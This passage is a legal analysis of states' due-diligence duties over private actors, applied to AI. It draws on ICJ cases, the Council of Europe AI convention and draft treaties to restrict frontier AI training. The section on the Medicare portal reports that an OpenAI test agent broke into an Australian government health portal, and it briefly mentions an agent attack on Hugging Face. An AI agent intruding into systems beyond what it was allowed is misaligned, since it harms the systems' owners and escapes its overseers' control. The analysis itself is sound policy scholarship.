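In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, in *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, because it had kept a close watch on the strait and experts reported that lookouts on the shore would have noticed it. The court also found that Albania had warned nobody. According to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

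Albania's control of its coast did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But that control kept Britain from gathering direct evidence, so the court accepted circumstantial evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note, quotes the dissent of the Soviet judge, Krylov, who objected to condemning a state on probabilities. The court later awarded Britain about £844,000, a debt Albania settled only in the 1990s, for $2 million.

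In November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found no proof that they had acted for the Iranian state when they stormed the building. In 1980 it still held Iran responsible, because Iran had failed to protect the embassy as treaties on diplomatic relations required. Iranian officials knew of the danger, had received the embassy's calls for help and had the means to respond, as they had shown that February when they helped to end an earlier occupation of the embassy. After Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the seizure, the continuing detention became an act of the Iranian state. The court ordered Iran to free the hostages and make reparation.

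*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, concerned the everyday supervision of a lawful factory. Uruguay had let a Finnish company build a pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and keep administrative control over private as well as public operators. It found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform and consult Argentina before authorising the mill. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had regulated the mill carelessly or that the mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open.

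A state may also have to restrain people outside its territory. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the court found that the genocide was not Serbia's act, because Serbia had not controlled the killing, but that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had supplied and financed the Bosnian Serb army, and its leaders knew of a serious risk but did not use their influence to prevent the killing. How much Serbia had to do depended on its capacity to influence the killers, which the court judged by distance and by political and other ties. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that any effort would have failed. Yet the court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre.

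### Private emitters in the 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the court drew on all these decisions to answer questions from the General Assembly about climate change. Its opinion, reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), is not binding, but lawyers treat such opinions as strong authority on existing law. The court concluded that a state may be responsible if it has not taken the legislative and regulatory measures needed to limit greenhouse gas emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The judges replied that this question does not arise, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate.

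A state meets this duty through a national system that includes legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and it must monitor how the system works. Arms control treaties impose similar duties. The opinion does not detail what a government must require of companies. Van Asselt (2025) pointed out in *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further three weeks earlier by listing specific duties to legislate for companies. A commentary from the University of Auckland suggested that the ICJ's brevity about private actors could be a strength, since it keeps attention on governments.

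The opinion rests on a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the court did not consider whether a similar duty applies to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies instead on human rights law. States must protect life against foreseeable threats, including natural disasters and disease, and the article argues that a state is also responsible for threats that start on its territory and reach people abroad. It says this "clearly" applies to AI development.

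That conclusion is hasty. The article relies partly on the Inter-American Court, which was interpreting a convention the United States has never ratified, and the US government has long resisted applying its human rights treaties outside its territory. The argument also requires a real threat to life, so it could support a duty to control models that help people make pathogens, but it would do little for a government whose website an AI agent had entered.

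### What makes the standard stricter

The court said in the climate opinion that due diligence becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely and more serious. The standard combines the two factors, so a small chance of very grave harm may call for strict controls. A state that stores nerve agent precursors, for example, cannot excuse weak security by pointing out that terrorists seldom attack chemical plants.

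A state's responsibility also depends on what it knows about a risk. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess it, although a country without the resources to do so may have an excuse. For climate change, the judges could rely on decades of reports from an intergovernmental panel, and they called the standard "stringent". Governments and experts disagree much more about the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI, which would make it harder to persuade a court to apply an equally strict standard.

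Richer and better-governed states must do more, and each state must do more as its capacity grows. If an affordable technology can reduce a risk, a court will expect a state to use it. A poor state can more easily excuse having few inspectors than having no criminal statute, because a treaty duty to legislate requires it to pass the law, not just to try.

The court said that recommended technical norms, though not binding, may also help show what due diligence requires. A government could therefore cite the IAEA's security recommendations or the OPCW's criteria for national laws as evidence of what a careful state does.

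### Proof and remedies

A government that sues another state for failing to exercise due diligence must identify a duty that bound that state at the time. It must also show that the other state knew or should have known of the risk and failed to take reasonable measures within its power. It usually does not have to prove damage to establish responsibility. The duty to prevent genocide is an exception, since a state breaches it only if genocide takes place.

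Compensation requires damage and, in the court's words, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The judges said this link can be proved in climate cases but refused to presume it. If several states contributed to the harm, a victim may claim against each one separately, and a court may divide responsibility among them.

It is therefore easy to prove that a state failed to pass an arms control law, but hard to win compensation for that failure. The neighbour in the example above would have to show that a statute would probably have stopped the chemist, and that is uncertain even in the Aum Shinrikyo case. The claim would be stronger if officials had known about the laboratory and done nothing.

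A state that breaches its duty must still perform it and end any continuing wrong, whether or not the breach caused damage. A court could order the state to pass the missing law or enforce an existing one, and could require assurances that the breach will not recur. If the breach caused damage, the state owes full reparation. It must restore the earlier situation where possible and pay for losses it cannot reverse, and it may have to apologise or otherwise acknowledge the wrong. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argued that work on AI governance has focused on preventing harm and neglected cross-border compensation, and outlined a global compensation system. Such a system could pay victims who cannot prove what a foreign regulator should have done, though Tran acknowledged that rivalry between states is an obstacle.

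### Why states do not sue over missing arms control laws

No government appears to have brought an international court case against another for failing to implement an arms control treaty against private persons. One practical obstacle is that the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends disputes there by mutual consent, so a state that hasn't passed the required law can refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention provides only for consultations and complaints to the Security Council, and Resolution 1540 has no clause on disputes.

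The claimant would also gain little. Until an attack happens, the lack of a statute injures no particular state. Under the court's reasoning on climate and human rights treaties, any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could probably demand that another end its breach, because all parties share an interest in the ban. But a party that suffered no injury cannot claim compensation for itself. At best, it would win an order requiring the other party to pass a law, which the OPCW already sends lawyers to help states do.

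States also have diplomatic reasons not to bring claims. A third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have incomplete laws, so many possible claimants would invite a claim against themselves. Evidence of careless supervision often comes from intelligence agencies that do not want to reveal it in court. Governments that suspect a serious breach also usually care more about the other government's own weapons than about its control of private laboratories. The Marshall Islands sued Britain, India and Pakistan in 2014 over their own duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and the court dismissed all three cases without reaching the merits.

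The treaties' own compliance procedures probably do not prevent claims under the general rules of state responsibility. The judges considered a similar objection about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has a compliance committee, and found no sign that states had meant to exclude those rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members stronger powers, including suspension, but nothing in it clearly rules out other claims.

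Related treaties show that such claims can succeed when a court has jurisdiction. In 2024 the court held that Russia had breached the convention on terrorist financing by failing to investigate private persons whom Ukraine accused of funding armed groups. Ukraine got a declaration but no compensation. Belgium's case over Hissène Habré came even closer to a claim about missing legislation, since Senegal had taken some 20 years to give its courts the jurisdiction that the Torture Convention required. Senegal passed the law before Belgium sued, so the court could not rule on that complaint, but it found that the delay had affected Senegal's other duties. A small state that fears such a lawsuit may therefore be able to avoid one easily by passing the required law.

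### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

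OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tips. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company later apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). No published source shows that Australia made a legal claim against the United States, so the claim tested here is hypothetical.

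No treaty between the two countries required the United States to supervise AI developers, so Australia would have to rely on the duty from *Corfu Channel*. Governments disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but the United States has not accepted a binding version. The United States could also argue that a company cannot violate another country's sovereignty, because only states have a duty to respect it. Australia could answer that the *Corfu Channel* duty must cover private acts that would be unlawful if a state committed them, because otherwise it would give no protection against private groups.

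Knowledge would be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, and nothing suggests that American officials knew earlier. Australia would have to argue that those officials should have foreseen the general danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in July that a frontier developer had judged one of its general-purpose models too dangerous for public release, and saw this as a sign that AI was approaching autonomous cyber capability. But the United States could reply that foreseeing a general danger is much less than knowing about a minefield, as Albania did, and that OpenAI's widely reported attack on the AI platform Hugging Face came only in July.

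Australia has a better case on what the United States could have done. The Carnegie Endowment also described a US export-control directive that made Anthropic, another American developer, suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government that can do this has far more capacity to influence developers than Serbia had to influence the forces at Srebrenica. Existing American law may also have left a gap. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a commentary on the Hugging Face attack, pointed out that the main US computer crime statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI had intended that intrusion. Australia could argue that Washington had the means to make developers contain and report on their agents but did not do so.

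The best American answer is that Australia had not done so either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law, though no court tested this, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It would be awkward for Australia to accuse the United States of failing to meet a standard that was missing from Australian law. Australia could reply that what due diligence requires depends on a state's position, and that the country where OpenAI develops and tests its models has more reason to regulate those tests than a country whose websites the models visit.

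Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor", and describes the portal as a dated system with no sensitive data. Although the harm was slight, Australia could still seek a declaration and assurances, since responsibility does not usually depend on damage. It might claim the cost of its investigation, but the United States would point out that Australia's own systems had missed the breach and that OpenAI's email had sat unread for a day and a half. OpenAI's apology would not count as satisfaction from the US government, because the company does not speak for the government.

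Australia could not take the dispute to the International Court of Justice without American consent, because in the 1980s the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. A diplomatic claim would also risk straining relations with Washington. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 had already caused friction, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

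The government turned to domestic law, and in November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced plans for a new AI regulator. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another was to examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would hold a company responsible for its omissions much as international law holds a state responsible.

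A claim over the June breach would probably fail because Australia could not show that the United States knew enough in time. If another American developer's agent broke into a foreign government's system in 2027, the United States would find it much harder to argue that it had not known enough in time.

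## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its choice over private companies

Australia and the United States helped negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also mentions human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States has signed the convention, but Australia has not. It is not yet in force, so it would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, but it is the only treaty that shows what governments have been willing to promise about private AI companies.

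### Two sets of duties in Article 3

The convention aims to make everything done with an AI system, from design to retirement, "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Article 3(1) (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors that act on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

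The same company can belong to both groups. If a city hires a software firm to assess welfare claims, the full convention applies to that work, but if a bank buys the same software to decide on loans, the state has the choice.

Chapters II to VI deal with transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy, remedies and risk management. For example, states must give people an effective way to complain to an authority, and must require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". A government that applies these chapters to companies still has to write the actual rules. The chapters don't require criminal penalties, whereas Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The nearest thing to a ban is a duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state that makes this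 assessment and decides against a ban has complied.

The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation, makes the alternative look easy to satisfy. A state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it need not pass new legislation and may rely on "administrative and voluntary measures". On this reading, a government could cite a code of conduct that companies have signed. If the companies ignored the code, the government would struggle to argue that it had addressed the risks, but the treaty gives nobody the power to rule on whether it had. The report says the drafters expect states that choose this route to develop their approach over time, but sets no deadline.

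Stoyanova (2025) finds in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the two options are hard to tell apart, because both let the state choose its measures. She also argues that general wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, since human rights law already requires states to protect people from private harm. The choice still affects accountability. A state that applies the chapters has to explain how it gives effect to each principle, including the complaints procedure, while a state that takes other measures can decide which risks need attention.

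### National security, defence and research

A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, whoever carries them out, as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. A developer that trains a model for an army acts for a public authority, so the full convention would normally apply to that work, but the defence exclusion exempts it. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian purposes of systems that also serve security purposes, so it would apply if a hospital used the same model.

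For frontier developers, the exclusion for research and development probably matters most. It covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion probably would not have applied to the OpenAI test that led to the Medicare breach, because the agent could reach outside systems and so could have interfered with privacy. A training run in a sealed data centre would probably be exempt even if the resulting model were dangerous. Under the explanatory report, a model's design and development should also comply once the model is released, but that is after training has ended.

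The convention also does not provide for developer licences, training compute thresholds or declarations about data centres. According to the explanatory report, it is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such.

### A conference without inspectors

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on how it has carried out Article 3(1) for both groups, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The conference decides the format of the reports and has no fixed timetable for meeting. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks.

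The conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the convention, which parties should take into account in good faith. It cannot send inspectors or suspend a party for failing to regulate companies. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, so one party cannot take another to court under the convention without the other's consent.

The provisions on domestic oversight are firmer. Each party must have at least one independent and impartial mechanism with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This is stricter in one respect than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a National Authority but does not require it to be independent. However, the mechanism oversees the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a state has relied on a voluntary code for private companies, its overseer may have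 no binding rule to enforce against them.

### How the choice entered the text

In 2020 a Council of Europe committee studied whether a treaty was feasible and set out the case for a framework convention, which states general principles and leaves the details to each party. As Stoyanova recounts, the committee thought that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules might hinder innovation.

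The first drafts, of June 2022 and January 2023, nevertheless treated public and private AI "providers" and "users" alike and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct regulation of private actors and most of those rights.

By December 2023 negotiators were considering three versions of the convention's scope, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). Option A covered all relevant activities without distinguishing between public and private actors. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and asked states to "take appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C began with the same general scope as Option A, but another clause required states to address risks from private actors only "progressively". The final text keeps Option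 B's division between public and private actors, requires states to address risks from private actors, and lets a state choose something close to Option A through its declaration.

Negotiators weakened other provisions between the December draft and the final text. The draft would have required states to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on unacceptable uses, but the final text requires them only to assess the need for one. They dropped a proposed article on protecting whistleblowers. Both provisions were in square brackets in the draft, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

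The public record does not show which governments wanted the choice. The drafting group met in private, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents in 2025, the secretariat told her they were not publicly accessible. The best evidence points to the United States. In January 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that the EU was preparing to push back against a private-sector "carve-out", according to a headline listed in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part as an observer. Euractiv described the attempt to secure the carve-out as American-led. Stoyanova also notes the view that American involvement weakened the safeguards and led to civil society groups being excluded from the drafting. The US government was then relying mainly on voluntary commitments from the leading developers,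 so the choice would have suited it, but other governments may have wanted it too.

In a statement that CAIDP reproduces, the Council of Europe said the two options were necessary "because of the differences in legal systems around the world". This reason is unconvincing, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties with equally varied legal systems to apply its bans to private persons. More plausibly, some governments did not want to promise to regulate their AI companies and might have refused to sign. A treaty with weaker duties but more parties may be worth having if those governments ratify it, which the United States has not yet done.

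The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was among the critics, having argued since 2020 that the treaty should cover private actors. In April 2024 it regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", which CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* described as a potentially significant loophole. The Assembly had already concluded that companies' voluntary principles were inadequate on their own. It could not change the text, so it urged member states to apply the convention fully to private actors when they ratified, as DataGuidance's *CoE Parliamentary Assembly issues opinion on draft AI convention* reports. A government that agrees with the critics can therefore remove most of the difference between the duties on its public bodies and those on its companies, but it cannot make other governments do the same.

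### Norway, Ukraine and the European Union

Only three of the convention's signatories have made declarations about private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

| | Norway | Ukraine | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of declaration | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| Approach | Apply Chapters II to VI | Take other appropriate measures | Apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act |
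| Private activities covered | All | All | Placing on the market, making available and using AI systems in the EU |
| Laws named | None | None | AI Act; other EU law may also apply |
| Ratified | No | No | Yes |

Norway's declaration repeats the treaty's first option in a single sentence. Ukraine's repeats the second and names no measure, so companies cannot learn from it what to expect. Ukraine separately excludes the territory under Russian occupation from the convention until it regains control there.

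The EU's declaration is more specific but also narrower. It covers companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there, a limit that Norway's wording does not have. A developer in California with European customers is covered. A company that trained a model in Europe and offered it only elsewhere seems not to be, although the convention itself covers private development, subject to the research exclusion.

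Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants in all three places. In the EU, the convention would change almost nothing for the company, because the AI Act already regulates such software and the EU plans no separate law for the convention. The member states' ministers decided in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) to implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Once the convention is in force, it may make those rules harder to repeal, since the EU would have to replace them with others that met its treaty obligations.

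In Norway, the company would be affected by whatever national rules followed ratification. The government would have to include remedies, for example, so a rejected applicant would need enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. Norway takes part in the EU's single market and also plans to adopt the AI Act, so its rules may be much the same as the EU's.

In Ukraine, the company might be subject to a binding regulation, receive official guidance or be invited to sign a code of conduct. The declaration would be compatible with any of these. Ukraine is also a candidate for EU membership, which would require it to adopt the AI Act. That would probably affect the company more than the convention would.

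### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026), whose Secretary General is the depositary, announced the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late September, the Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that the depositary's table still showed no other ratification. In October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only the European Union's ratification.

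Some web pages wrongly describe the treaty as in force or about to enter into force. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It listed Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but Britain and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed in its own name.

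The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The EU also decided that only the Union should join, because it considers that it has exclusive power over the subject. For now, the three must therefore come from the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU's 27 states might still join later, because the EU wants one vote in the conference for each of them, and if it does not get all 27, the European Commission should propose that the states join too. But the conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention takes effect, so this plan does not help to bring it into force.

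Portfolio gives two likely reasons for the delay. Ratification may require parliamentary approval and new domestic rules, and governments may fear that the conference will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors do not join. Until they ratify, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but they do not have to regulate any company. Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments signal support.

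The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification if enough of the five states are Council of Europe members. If that happened in mid-November 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 March 2027, and those states' first reports on what they had done about private companies would be due by March 2029.

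## Draft treaties that would make states license, declare and restrict frontier AI

Researchers outside government have drafted treaties much stricter than the Council of Europe's convention. The drafts would require states to forbid some training runs and report others to an international body. No government has adopted any of them, but the most detailed can be compared clause by clause with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

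Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their agreement would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing models. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would handle reports and monitoring. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as initial members, would oversee the agency.

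### Duties over private developers

The MIRI draft regulates models by their training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Each party must ban "any entity within its jurisdiction" from carrying out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban covers companies, universities and the state's own laboratories. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires a report and international approval before it starts, while smaller runs require neither.

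The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, or further training of a model after its main training run. This cap also covers any training of a model that predates the agreement, which the draft counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many such models, so nobody can recall them, but states could still stop companies from improving them much.

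The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could apply that test to a partly trained model, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would find this rule easier to apply than the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose, because it depends on the amount of computation used. A company with a harmless purpose would need an exemption in advance, which the agency could grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

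To enforce these limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Each party must ensure that every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, is in a facility declared to the agency. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each party must find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of them. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. The party must update it at least every 90 days. Owners may keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, but any transfer of AI chips, even within a country, requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval.

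"Ensures" suggests a duty of result, so a state might be in breach if a company hid a cluster from it, even if the responsible ministry had been diligent. For sales of smaller numbers of chips, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody assembles them into a cluster.

The 120-day deadline is optimistic. Scher and colleagues cite the American statute and regulations on chemical weapons as a precedent for restricting private industry, but those regulations came more than two years late. To meet the deadline, most parliaments would have to pass the necessary laws before the agreement entered into force.

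Developers can also improve models through better methods, without using more compute. The draft therefore requires states to prohibit some research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and to monitor other work in the same areas. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, remains lawful. Each party must create or empower a domestic agency that explains the limits to researchers and penalizes those who break them. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, and the international agency could track where former AI researchers work.

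Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people would concentrate power far more. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others may think it doesn't justify the surveillance.

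The draft also protects whistleblowers, including employees and contractors, who report violations in good faith. An employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a training run was larger than the company declared. States must prevent dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, and must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. A confidentiality agreement cannot block such a report. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause protecting whistleblowers.

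### What the chemical treaty has and the draft lacks

| Subject | Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles VI and VII | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on private conduct | Covers everything the treaty forbids to states | Covers superintelligence, large training runs and some research |
| Penalties | Criminal law for all prohibited activities | Penalties for banned research only |
| Nationals abroad | Criminal law must reach them | No clause |
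| National office | A National Authority for the whole treaty | An agency for research restrictions |
| Reports on national laws | Required | No clause |
| Declarations | Yearly, by sites above the thresholds | Before each run above 10²² FLOP, with chip registers every 90 days |
| Permission for lawful work | Left mainly to national law | International approval above 10²² FLOP |
| Inspection | Short visits to selected sites | Continuous monitoring of declared clusters |

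The MIRI draft contains no general duty to enact criminal law. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence. This wording is close to that of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the United States went fifteen years without a criminal statute. Only the article on research calls for penalties and for statutes to support them. But a company could exceed the training limit without doing any banned research, by running a well-known method on more chips. A state could argue that it had banned such runs by making them a licensing offence with a modest fine, which a developer might be willing to pay if it expected large profits from the model.

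The draft also doesn't require states to punish their nationals for what they do abroad. If an American engineer moved to a country outside the agreement and helped train a banned model there, the United States would have no treaty duty to prosecute her. The draft relies instead on keeping AI chips away from such countries. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence, but the draft does not include this.

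The domestic agency's duties cover only research. A government could leave the training reports to its science ministry and the chip register to its trade ministry, and nobody would be responsible for the whole scheme.

Parties would also have no duty to tell one another what laws they have passed. Any party could raise a concern and expect clarification within five days, but it would first have to notice that another party had not passed a law.

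Negotiators could fill these gaps with a few sentences. Scher and colleagues present the text as an example for experts to revise. They may have paid less attention to criminal law because inspectors at the data centre could see a forbidden run and have it stopped. But inspectors can watch only the clusters they know about. A company that hides a cluster has more to fear from prosecutors than from inspectors, and its managers would fear prison more than a fine that the company pays.

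### A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose Canada has joined the agreement and a Canadian company wants to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the threshold for the ban. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance, training would take about a year on 16 H100 chips. The company plans to use 200, which would take about a month.

| Stage | Company | Canadian government | International agency |
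|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Keeps them in a declared facility | Lists them on its register | Coordinates monitoring of their use |
| Report | Supplies its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP | Reports the run before it begins | Examines the material and may ask for more |
| Approval | Waits for permission | Admits the inspectors | Lists the training methods that the run may use |
| Training | Makes only small changes approved in advance | Makes the company obey any order to pause | May request copies of the model and order a pause |
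| Afterwards | Provides the model for tests if asked | Reports any further run above 10²² FLOP | May test the model |

Inspectors representing the United States and China must be at the facility and give written approval before training starts, and either side may refuse. The draft sets no deadline for their answer and does not require them to explain it. A Canadian company would therefore need approval from two foreign governments whose companies compete with it.

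*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives applicants better terms than the MIRI draft. It replaces the two-member council with a council of 15 states. If the agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days, that counts as approval. The agency may extend that period repeatedly, but the state can appeal against excessive delay. The agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the agency in the MIRI draft passes everything it receives to the United States and China.

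Canada would need a law that makes the company hand over its code and data, admit foreign inspectors and stop when ordered. Without one, the company could refuse to cooperate, and Canada would be in breach if the run went ahead. The law would also have to protect trade secrets. Under the draft, inspectors may not take data or storage devices from the site, and the agency must log access to the training data, but it may request copies of the model.

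After the main run, the company would probably want to train the model further to follow instructions. It could use up to 10²³ FLOP for this, but would need new approval to use more than 10²². The draft caps each run and does not expressly add successive runs together, so a company might try to split a large job into smaller ones. If the company had instead wanted to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to improve an existing model, the ban would have applied from the start, because that is five times the limit for post-training.

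If the company secretly used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Canada found out, Canada would have to halt the run and report it, and training could resume only with the agency's approval. The agreement would not require Canada to punish anyone.

Another government that suspected a hidden run could ask for a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own companies, while Canada could not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it.

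### Other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. That treaty is stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect, because states would have to prohibit the possession and use of models above the limit as well as their development. Prohibiting possession and use would have been easier in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since released many models above the limit.

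Miotti's draft treaty leaves regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP to each state. States must make developers show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would also have to test emergency plans for stopping a training run or cutting off access to a model. They would report large concentrations of chips to "relevant international authorities", but would only promise to negotiate creating an agency. The treaty makes each state responsible for regulating dangerous developers under its jurisdiction but does not require criminal penalties.

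Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prefer a conditional treaty. A developer could train a model of any size as long as the risk remained acceptable. Government AI safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure the developer paused. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers, much as banks do, and report how much compute each customer used.

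This design would give up fewer of AI's benefits, but it depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues describe as immature. They quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute might also hesitate to stop one of its country's most valuable companies. The treaty gives states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, so a weak regulator would remain a problem even if the tests improved.

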